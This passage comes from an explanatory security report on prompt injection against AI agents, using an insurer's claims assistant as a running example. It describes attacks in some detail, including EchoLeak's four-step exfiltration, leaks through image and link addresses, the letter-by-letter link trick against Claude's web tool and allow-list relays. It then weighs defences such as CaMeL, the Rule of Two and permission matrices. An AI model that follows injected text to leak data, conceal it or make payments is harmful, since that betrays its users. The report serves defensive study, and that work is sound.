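Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "Auto Mode" that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of this mode in August 2026. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode, which worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

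Rehberger arranged a web page and its files so that the agent, while trying to complete an ordinary request for a summary, would run his code as a side effect of its own reasonable steps. The agent did refuse to run an unknown program it found along the way. The page contained no request for anything harmful, so a classifier that looks for hostile instructions would have found nothing. Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable, since the definition requires instructions, but the harm to the user is the same either way.

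The test result was accurate for what it covered. Even if all 720 runs had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for attacks of the same kind. The runs provide almost no evidence about other kinds of attack. A CISO who sees a score of zero should ask who wrote the attacks and whether those people could revise the attacks after seeing them fail.

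Gray Swan repeated its contest through August 2026 and is now running a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents as companies deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

### How small rates add up

Attackers can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

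| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success against a model that is ten times as robust. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt requires a new insurance policy and a plausible claim, but much less of one if the attacker can post the same text on a thousand web pages.

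Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others. The average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who picks a scenario at random and tries it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because the attempts either all work or all fail.

The contest results show some of this clustering. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

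An attacker who learns from each failure and changes the wording may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and can reuse any attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Minor variations on one template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

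The first successful attack on the insurer might therefore be followed by others. If 10 hostile emails arrive each month and each has a 1% chance of working, the insurer would lose an average of 50 pounds a month, which it could easily absorb. But if a fraudster finds an email that works half the time and sends it with 100 claims, the insurer would lose about 25,000 pounds, possibly in one afternoon.

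Repeated attempts also give the insurer a chance to detect an attack before it succeeds. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine their attacks. A claims handler should investigate a run of rejected payment requests, or several small claims with oddly similar wording.

### Will better models make the problem minor?

The case for optimism is that success rates have fallen quickly. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview, a model that wasn't on general sale at the time. In OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection, the success rate fell by a factor of about 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If this continues, an ordinary fraudster may find it easier to forge a receipt than to hijack the assistant. Most security measures are imperfect,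 and companies use them anyway once attacks become difficult enough.

It is less clear that more capable models are automatically more robust. Dziemian and colleagues compared the 13 models' attack success rates with their scores on a test of difficult science questions and found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the flagship, Sol, was slightly easier to attack than the less capable Luna (3.77% against 2.94%). How a developer trains a model against injection seems to matter more than the model's general ability. Resistance to injection has still improved recently, but a company can't assume that the newest or most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

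Letting a model reason for longer doesn't consistently help either. It made Kimi K2 somewhat more robust when the researchers replayed successful attacks against it. But with Opus 4.8's safeguards on, the few successful attacks occurred only when the model was allowed to reason before acting.

The argument for always assuming some risk is that training only lowers the odds of a successful injection, whereas a parameterised query rules out a whole class of attack, whatever the attacker types. Success rates measured today also cover only today's attacks, and attackers can use better models too. OpenAI's GPT-Red can already search for injections automatically. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI strengthened Atlas, its browser agent, in December 2025 after finding a new class of attack in internal tests, and that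 it expected the problem to persist.

The two views differ mainly on what a company may do if the success rate is low. Optimists are probably right that successful injections will become rare for well-protected assistants doing routine work. That would justify letting the claims assistant read email from strangers and approve small payments, but not unlimited ones, because a single successful injection could then cost more than all the routine work had saved. David C advises companies to assume that an injection could do the worst the assistant's tools allow and, as OWASP also recommends, to limit what those tools can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

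## How do attackers get data out through an AI assistant, and what stops them?

An attacker can steal data through an AI assistant that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send information out. Removing any one of these stops the theft, even when the attacker's text fools the model. The insurer's claims assistant needs all three to do its job. Some newer designs let an assistant keep all three with much less risk, but it completes fewer tasks.

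### The three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described and named the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. A model may follow instructions in anything it reads, so an attacker who can get text to the model can tell it to fetch private data and send that data elsewhere.

Each condition is fairly harmless without the others. An attacker can manipulate a chatbot that reads public web pages, but can't extract private data if the chatbot has none. If an assistant reads only documents written by trusted staff, an outsider's instructions don't reach it. An assistant that reads both hostile emails and claim files can't send data to an attacker if it can only show plain text to a claims handler.

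The claims assistant opens claim files, reads emails from strangers and sends emails, so it meets all three conditions. A fraudster could try to make it send out another customer's medical report. The test covers only data theft, though. A fraudulent 500-pound payment requires hostile text and a payment tool, but no private data has to leave the insurer.

Companies can create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, even if each tool is safe by itself. Willison points out that the suppliers can't prevent this. A CISO therefore has to apply the test to everything an assistant can reach, and repeat it whenever someone adds a tool.

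### Ways out

Many chat windows automatically load images from the web. The browser requests each image from its address, which can include other text. If a hidden instruction makes the model add an image whose address ends in a claimant's bank details, the browser sends those details to the attacker's server, and the user may see only a broken image.

A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a link carried data from the user's inbox in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

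Researchers have demonstrated many other channels. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, collects most of the later cases in this table.

| Channel | How the data leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The browser loads an address that contains the data | Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 |
| Link | The user clicks an address that contains the data | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 |
| Web search | The assistant searches for an address that contains the data | Notion, 2025 |
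| Email | An image in the assistant's message loads when the user opens it | Microsoft Copilot Cowork, 2026 |
| Shared code | The assistant writes the data where the attacker can read it | GitHub's connector for AI tools, 2025 |
| File upload | The assistant uploads files to the attacker's account | Claude Cowork, 2026 |

Microsoft let Copilot Cowork email the user's own inbox without approval. Images in those messages could leak links for downloading the user's files, even though the messages went to nobody else.

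Some of these leaks leave no trace on the company's network. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers hid instructions in an email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent ran on the provider's servers and sent the data from there, so the company's monitoring could miss it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

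In principle, any action can carry data if the model can vary it and the attacker can observe it. A fraudster who persuaded the claims assistant to pay exactly £47.12 could read the digits 4712, half of someone's account number, from their own bank statement. Stealing a whole file this way would be slow and expensive, but the example shows that an agent can still leak data through its other actions when web traffic is blocked.

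### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information but does not reproduce it.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. The attack began when they later asked Copilot an ordinary question and its search picked up the email along with internal documents. Four boundaries then failed in turn:

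1. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the email read like a request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
2. Copilot put the outsider's email and the company's confidential documents into the same context window, so the email's instructions could affect what Copilot did with the documents.
3. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one, which also worked for images.
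4. The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address given to it, so it passed the request, with the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began stripping images and the less common kind of link from incoming external content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's external communications.

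Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 on a ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The flaw made data theft possible in a product that thousands of companies used, but nobody is known to have used it against a customer. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed user data.

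Reddy and Gujral also assessed which defences should have worked at each step. They expected labels around external text to help with the early steps but not to stop the final leak. They expected a strict limit on where images can load from to stop that leak, however the attacker worded the email. This assessment is theoretical, and Microsoft did have such a limit, which failed because one approved service would relay a request to any address.

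### A hole in Claude's web tool

In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a web page could extract personal details from Anthropic's Claude. Claude can draw on facts from a user's earlier conversations and open web pages, so it met all three conditions.

To prevent data theft, Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to opening exact addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned. Ordinary code enforced the rule. An attacker could use a web page to tell Claude to add the user's name to an address and open it, but the tool would not open it.

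However, the tool also opened links it found on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Every link was already on the page, so Claude never had to compose an address, but the links it opened spelled out the answer. Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. At one character per link, a British sort code and account number would take 14 requests.

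This was a researcher's demonstration, and Willison's account doesn't mention any criminal use. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches, so Claude can no longer use the tool to follow harmless links on those pages either.

### Closing the exits

Anthropic's fix was typical. Willison lists more than a dozen such flaws in major products since 2023, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Attackers can still manipulate the model after such a fix, but they can't get data out through that route.

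Blocking outgoing traffic usually limits an assistant less than removing either of the other conditions, because an assistant that can't read private data or outside text is often useless. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts the web requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still distort an answer in this mode. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's CISO, said the mode was meant for people at elevated risk, who would find the added protection worth the lost features. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

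Most companies can't block all outgoing traffic, so they use an allow-list, a list of destinations the assistant may contact. The software rejects everything else, whatever the model requests. Allow-lists have failed in several ways besides EchoLeak's relay:

- Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought it and received the data themselves.
- The default list in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests.
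- Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own programming interface. An attacker could supply a key to their own Anthropic account and have the agent upload the user's files to it.

In each case the software correctly enforced a list of domains, but an attacker could receive data at one of those domains. A safer list is short and specifies the account as well as the domain. The company also has to check that its controls cover every tool. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo, an assistant for workplace software, could leak tickets and documents despite an organisation-wide control on web searches.

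For the claims assistant, the most valuable allow-list is for email recipients. If the email system sends messages about a claim only to the address on file, a fraudster can't have another customer's medical report sent to a new address.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule based partly on Willison's test. It considers whether an agent can

- process untrustworthy input;
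- use sensitive systems or private data;
- change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session, which begins with an empty context window. If the task requires all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the company needs another reliable check. Unlike Willison's test, the rule also covers fraudulent payments, since a payment system counts as sensitive and a payment counts as a change.

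Meta illustrates the choices with an assistant that manages someone's inbox. It could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked.

Two of these choices would make the claims assistant useless. If it read only messages from trusted senders, it couldn't handle claims, and if it had no access to sensitive systems, it couldn't open a file or pay anyone. The insurer would have to choose the third and have a handler approve each payment and any email to a new recipient. The assistant would still save time by preparing the work, but it would no longer settle small claims by itself.

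This arrangement also depends on handlers reading what they approve. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid software developers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. According to Willison, Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic published the result when it made that check the default, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. A handler who sees a few payments an hour, each next to its repair quote, might do much better than a developer who clicks through dozens of prompts, but the result is poor enough that the insurer should test its handlers with fake requests.

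Meta acknowledges that people may approve warnings blindly, and says the rule supplements least privilege. The rule can also fail if the assistant keeps a memory, because a note planted in one session could take effect in a later one that appears to contain no untrusted text. Software would have to label the note as untrusted and keep that label across sessions.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

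An assistant can keep all three abilities more safely if the part that decides what to do never reads the attacker's text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and uses the tools. A quarantined model reads emails and documents but has no tools. The system stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, so the privileged model can give a command such as "show the user summary 1" without reading the summary.

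Researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a new action, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

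Their system, CaMeL, published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. For Bob's document, the steps are as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
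2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls each tool and stores the results, and the privileged model never sees them.
3. When a step requires understanding text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. The answer has to fit a set form, such as a single email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions, so the address remains untrusted because it came from the notes.
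5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tags. It might allow an email only if the recipient is trusted and may read everything in the message. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

The attacker's text can supply values to the program but can't add a step, as with a parameterised query. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives part of this idea a mathematical basis, using a small formal language in which changes to untrusted data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted.

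This protection works only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and somebody writes and maintains correct policies. Even then, an attacker can supply false data. For example, if the program is written to pay when the damage is covered, a hostile email may cause the quarantined model to answer that it is.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack messaging systems. Other researchers have since re-tested it, mostly to compare it with designs of their own. The widest comparison is by Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, who ran both systems on four benchmarks. These are their results with Alibaba's model Qwen3-max:

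| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacks that succeeded: no defence / CaMeL / ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence / CaMeL / ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in what the agent reads | 21.2% / 0% / 0% | 66.3% / 43.1% / 64.3% |
| ASB: instructions and planted memories | 40.2% / 10.4% / 4.2% | 71.5% / 45.3% / 67.2% |
| MCPTox: hostile tool descriptions | 38.1% / 12.3% / 6.1% | 67.2% / 44.4% / 65.4% |
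| AgentLAB: attacks spread over a long task | 76.3% / 35.2% / 29.4% | 62.4% / 40.1% / 61.1% |

CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. It also took an average of 81.7 seconds on a sample of AgentDojo cases, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defence. The other benchmarks show that its protection has limits. For example, CaMeL's privileged model treats tool descriptions as trusted input, even when they are hostile.

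Other re-tests agree about CaMeL's security but differ on how many ordinary tasks it completes. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and their results imply that CaMeL completed 49. Researchers promoting a rival design have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so these task scores may be somewhat low.

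Nikolaou and colleagues also give some idea of why tasks fail. CaMeL and their own system, CaMeLoT, both blocked the same 17 tasks under their security policies, and both failed on another 22 because the program didn't do what the user wanted. The privileged model has to write the program without seeing the data, which makes the program harder to get right.

Better models can reduce the second kind of failure. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They turned off the security policies, so these reductions don't include tasks a policy would have blocked.

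These benchmarks probably understate CaMeL's benefit when the model is strong. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so CaMeL could not improve the result. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so they didn't test CaMeL's main advantage, which is that an attacker can't add a new action by finding better wording.

### Successors in 2026

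ToolFence tries to avoid the lost tasks by letting the agent work as usual, one step at a time, reading what it finds as it goes. Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions and permitted sources for sensitive details, such as a payee. Ordinary software checks each action against the list. If the agent needs a step that isn't there, another model decides whether to add it.

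This flexibility helps with tasks such as logging in to a website that emails a one-time code, where the agent has to act on instructions in a message. But it also means relying again on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Li and colleagues found that attackers could spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looked necessary, and the reviewing model might then approve too much. ToolFence also can't detect a bad value supplied by the user. In one banking test, the user's request itself listed the attacker's account as the new landlord's.

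SecureClaw also keeps the step-by-step method. It completed 59 of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison, though CaMeL had the lowest attack rate.

CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL and adds a check of the whole program before it runs. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every claim the assistant opens must end in a payment, a refusal or a referral". CaMeLoT maps all the paths the program could take and tests each one against such rules. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends it back to the privileged model, which rewrites the program before the assistant takes any action. CaMeL must still check facts that are known only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

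Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way, because the privileged model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write long programs with a branch for everything the agent might encounter. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and attackers could still choose which branch an agent followed. For example, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it, because the program included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

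CaMeL can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, all three protected by CaMeL. They hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator put the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

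The researchers propose sending instructions and data separately, and having the interpreter block any instruction that contains data from a tool. In their tests, compared with ordinary CaMeL, this cut the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero and lowered the strongest models' task completion rate by less than one percentage point. An insurer whose claims assistant hands payments to a separate payments agent would need a similar safeguard.

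### The claims assistant under CaMeL's design

CaMeL assumes that a trusted user makes each request, but the claims assistant's work begins with an email from a stranger. The insurer would therefore have to supply the request itself, as a standing instruction for household claims. A model could turn it into a program, which staff would review once and use for every claim:

1. The quarantined model reads the email and returns only a claim number, a type of damage from a fixed list and an amount.
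2. The program opens the claim file and checks that the sender's address matches the one on file.
3. It checks that the policy covers this type of damage and that the amount is no more than 500 pounds.
4. It pays the bank account already on the policy record.
5. It sends a standard letter to the address on file.

The claimant would receive 320 pounds for the ruined carpet. A hidden instruction to send out another customer's medical report would fail, because the program has no step for doing so and this claimant can't read that customer's file. An instruction to pay a different account would also fail, because the account number would come from the email.

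The assistant would have to pass these requests to a handler, although a model could easily understand them:

| What the claimant writes | Why the design blocks it |
|---|---|
| "Please use my new bank account." | The account number comes from the email |
| "Send the photographs to my builder at this address." | The recipient comes from the email |
| "I'm writing for my mother, who is in hospital." | The sender isn't the person on file |
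| "Wait for the plumber's quote, then pay us half each." | The email sets out steps that aren't in the program |
| "Why did you pay for the carpet but not the wardrobe?" | A standard letter can't answer the question |

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this kind of loss and whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Some of the loss is also welcome, because fraudsters often try to change the payee. The insurer could relax the last restriction by letting the quarantined model reply to the claimant in its own words, but a hostile email might then lead it to promise money the insurer doesn't owe.

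The design doesn't prevent every fraudulent payment. The amount comes from the email, so hidden text could make the quarantined model report 500 pounds instead of 320, and the claimant would receive the extra money in their own account. A policy against untrusted amounts would stop this, but it would also stop every automatic payment, because claim amounts always come from claimants. This is much like an ordinary exaggerated claim, and the insurer can respond the same way, by comparing amounts with repair quotes and checking a sample of payments.

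Before building any of this, the insurer could run the program on last year's closed claims without making payments. The share of claims it passed to handlers would show how much of the expected saving would remain.

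## What are authority questions, and how do they differ from the other concerns?

Authority questions concern who may give an agent the power to act, for whom it acts, whether a particular action falls within its grant, who can revoke the grant and when it expires. A company has to answer them even if nobody ever attacks it. Tight permissions limit what an attacker can do through an agent and prevent some leaks, but they don't protect stolen weights or stop staff from pasting claim files into a chatbot.

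### Five questions about one payment

Suppose the claims assistant is about to pay a claimant 400 pounds for a damaged sofa. The payment system can confirm that the request came from the assistant's account and that the amount is under 500 pounds. The insurer still has to settle these questions:

- Who may grant the power to pay? The insurer's rules might let the head of claims delegate payments of up to 500 pounds. The engineer who creates the assistant's account has the technical means to set any limit, but no right to choose one.
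- For whom is the assistant acting? The claimant asked for the money, but the assistant acts for the insurer, or for a particular handler who told it to settle the claim.
- Does this payment fall within the grant? Permission to settle household claims doesn't cover a 400-pound refund on a motor policy.
- Who can revoke the grant? If payments start going wrong at two in the morning, the head of claims will be asleep, so someone on duty needs the power to stop them.
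- When does the grant expire? If the insurer introduced automatic payments to cope with a winter of storms, they should end in spring unless someone renews them.

A security team can test how often a hidden instruction takes over the assistant, but it can't determine by testing whether the limit should be 500 pounds or 200. That depends on how much loss the insurer will accept in return for faster payments, so someone with the authority to make that choice has to set the limit.

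Security engineers separate authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether to allow it. An agent can be correctly authenticated and still attempt something it should not be allowed to do.

### Authority and autonomy

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, defines authority as what an agent may do and autonomy as how independently it may do it. If two insurers each let an assistant pay up to 500 pounds, but only one requires a handler to approve each payment, the assistants have the same authority but different autonomy.

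Confusing autonomy with authority can lead a company to fix the wrong thing. If the assistant's account can pay any amount, requiring a handler's approval reduces the assistant's autonomy, but anyone who steals the account's credentials can still pay any amount. Limiting each payment to 500 pounds reduces the assistant's authority, but it can still make a hundred bad payments before anyone looks.

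The Security Autonomy Matrix is a table for recording both decisions. Zeltser wrote it for security teams' own agents but says the same columns work for any agent, including one that pays invoices. Without this record, a team has to reconstruct what its agents may do from tool settings and people's memories. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy.

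The matrix sorts actions into five classes: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. Each class gets its own level of autonomy, on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | A payment at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does all the work | A handler assesses the claim and pays it |
| L1, Advisory | The AI recommends, and a person acts | The assistant suggests 400 pounds, and a handler pays it |
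| L2, Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves each action | The assistant prepares the payment and waits for a handler's approval |
| L3, Conditional | The AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | The assistant pays up to 500 pounds and refers the rest |
| L4, Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards | The assistant pays any claim it accepts, and an auditor checks them later |

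In a summary for SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, because from L3 up no one has to approve each action in advance. The claims assistant is already at L3 for payments.

Each row of the matrix covers one workflow. The first column identifies the workflow, and the other five record decisions about it. The insurer's row might look like this:

| Column | The insurer's entry |
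|---|---|
| Workflow | Household claims, starting when a claimant's email arrives |
| Autonomy by action class | Read L3 (this claimant's file only); Write L3 (notes on the claim); Send L3 (standard letters to the address on file); Spend L3 (up to 500 pounds, to the account on file); Delete L0 |
| Accountable person | Head of household claims |
| Gate | A handler approves larger payments and writes any other letter |
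| Residual risk and safeguard | A false amount below the limit could get through, so handlers check a weekly sample against repair quotes |
| Reevaluation trigger and expiration | Two wrong payments in a month, or a new version of the model; six months |

The insurer would have to defend some of these entries. Zeltser advises that when an agent reads untrusted content such as inbound email, actions whose mistakes are damaging or hard to reverse should stay at L2 or below. A company that wants a higher level should tighten the limits on amounts or destinations. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the insurer can justify L3 for spending only because it has capped the amount and fixed the payee.

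An action is a Write rather than a Delete if the agent can undo it by itself, with the authority it already has. Marking a claim as closed is a Write if the assistant can reopen it. Overwriting a claimant's statement is a Delete, even if the insurer has a backup. Zeltser leaves backups out of the test because they can fail. If a team reclassified dangerous actions whenever it added a safeguard, its table would no longer describe what the agent could do. When one command combines several classes, the lowest of their levels applies. A command that paid a claimant and sent a personal letter would need a handler, because the letter needs one.

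When a row expires, every grant above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it. The assistant would keep working, but a handler would have to approve each action, including each file it opens. Zeltser intends this nuisance to make people renew on time. A significant model change also reopens the decision, because the agent's autonomy was based on its record with the old model.

The matrix takes effect only when somebody turns each entry into settings, and Zeltser concedes that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a grant, the company should lower the grant to a level it can enforce.

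### The confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy is much older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described an accident that had happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could tell the compiler to write debugging notes to a file of their choice. It also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, and staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory.

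The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write the debugging notes to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were destroyed.

Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user's for the debugging notes and its own for the statistics, with no way to specify which one to use. The code had been correct when written but became dangerous when staff later added the permission.

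The obvious repairs didn't work well. A check for the billing file's name would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy's colleagues added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file, but it would write the debugging notes using a capability supplied by the user. The user had none for the billing file, so typing that file's name would have no effect. Hardy had a stake in this approach as senior architect at Key Logic, which built an operating system around capabilities. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined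 the weaknesses of both.

#### The claims assistant as deputy

The claims assistant also takes direction from two sources. The insurer has given it an account that can open household claim files, and a claimant's email specifies which claim to deal with. Suppose a claimant writes, "Please send me the photographs for claim 20418," and the claim belongs to a neighbour. The claim system will open the file because the assistant's account has permission. If nothing checks whether the claimant also has the right to see it, the assistant will send them the neighbour's photographs. This can happen without any hidden text in the email, and the claimant may just have mistyped the number.

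With capabilities, the software would match the email to a policyholder and give the assistant a reference to only that person's file. The number 20418 would then be useless, just as the billing file's name would have been at Tymshare. For this reason, Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, recommends capabilities for AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

Hardy's compiler always used its powers as its programmers had specified, so engineers could work out in advance which power it needed for which file. A language model differs because a hidden instruction can change what it tries to do. Capabilities limit which files and accounts the assistant can access, but within those limits it can still be misled into paying the right claimant too much.

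The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five allied agencies, includes a scenario with larger sums. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

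### Three permissions for every action

A confused deputy is possible when a system checks only the deputy's permissions. A safer rule is to allow an action only if the user's rights, the agent's grant and the task's scope all permit it. If each sets a monetary limit, the lowest limit applies.

Suppose a handler who may approve up to 2,000 pounds tells the assistant to settle the sofa claim, for which the repair quote is 400 pounds. The assistant's own limit is 500 pounds. The task allows one payment of up to 400 pounds on this claim, to the account on file. The smallest of 2,000, 500 and 400 is 400, so the payment can go through. Small changes to the request give different results:

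| What happens | User's rights | Agent's grant | Task's scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handler asks the assistant to pay the 400-pound claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | The payment goes through |
| A trainee with a 250-pound limit asks for the same payment | No | Yes | Yes | The system blocks it |
| The handler asks the assistant to settle a 700-pound claim | Yes | No | Yes | The handler has to pay it directly |
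| The handler asks only for a summary, and hidden text in the claimant's email demands 400 pounds | Yes | Yes | No | The system blocks it |
| The handler asks the assistant to settle a claim, and a forged quote turns a 320-pound loss into 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The payment goes through |

The trainee's case is another example of the confused deputy. If the payment system checked only the assistant's limit, a trainee could get around the 250-pound rule by asking the assistant to pay. The payment based on the forged quote goes through because all three permissions allow it, and none of them shows whether the sofa was worth 400 pounds.

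The rule gives less protection when no handler is involved. If the assistant starts work whenever an email arrives, it acts under a standing instruction from the head of claims, whose rights are broad. Every email then begins a task that may end in a payment, so a hidden demand for 400 pounds no longer falls outside the task. The insurer has to protect itself by granting the assistant narrow rights and using ordinary software to set the scope of each task, for example by capping the payment at what the policy allows for a sofa.

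#### Handing work to another agent

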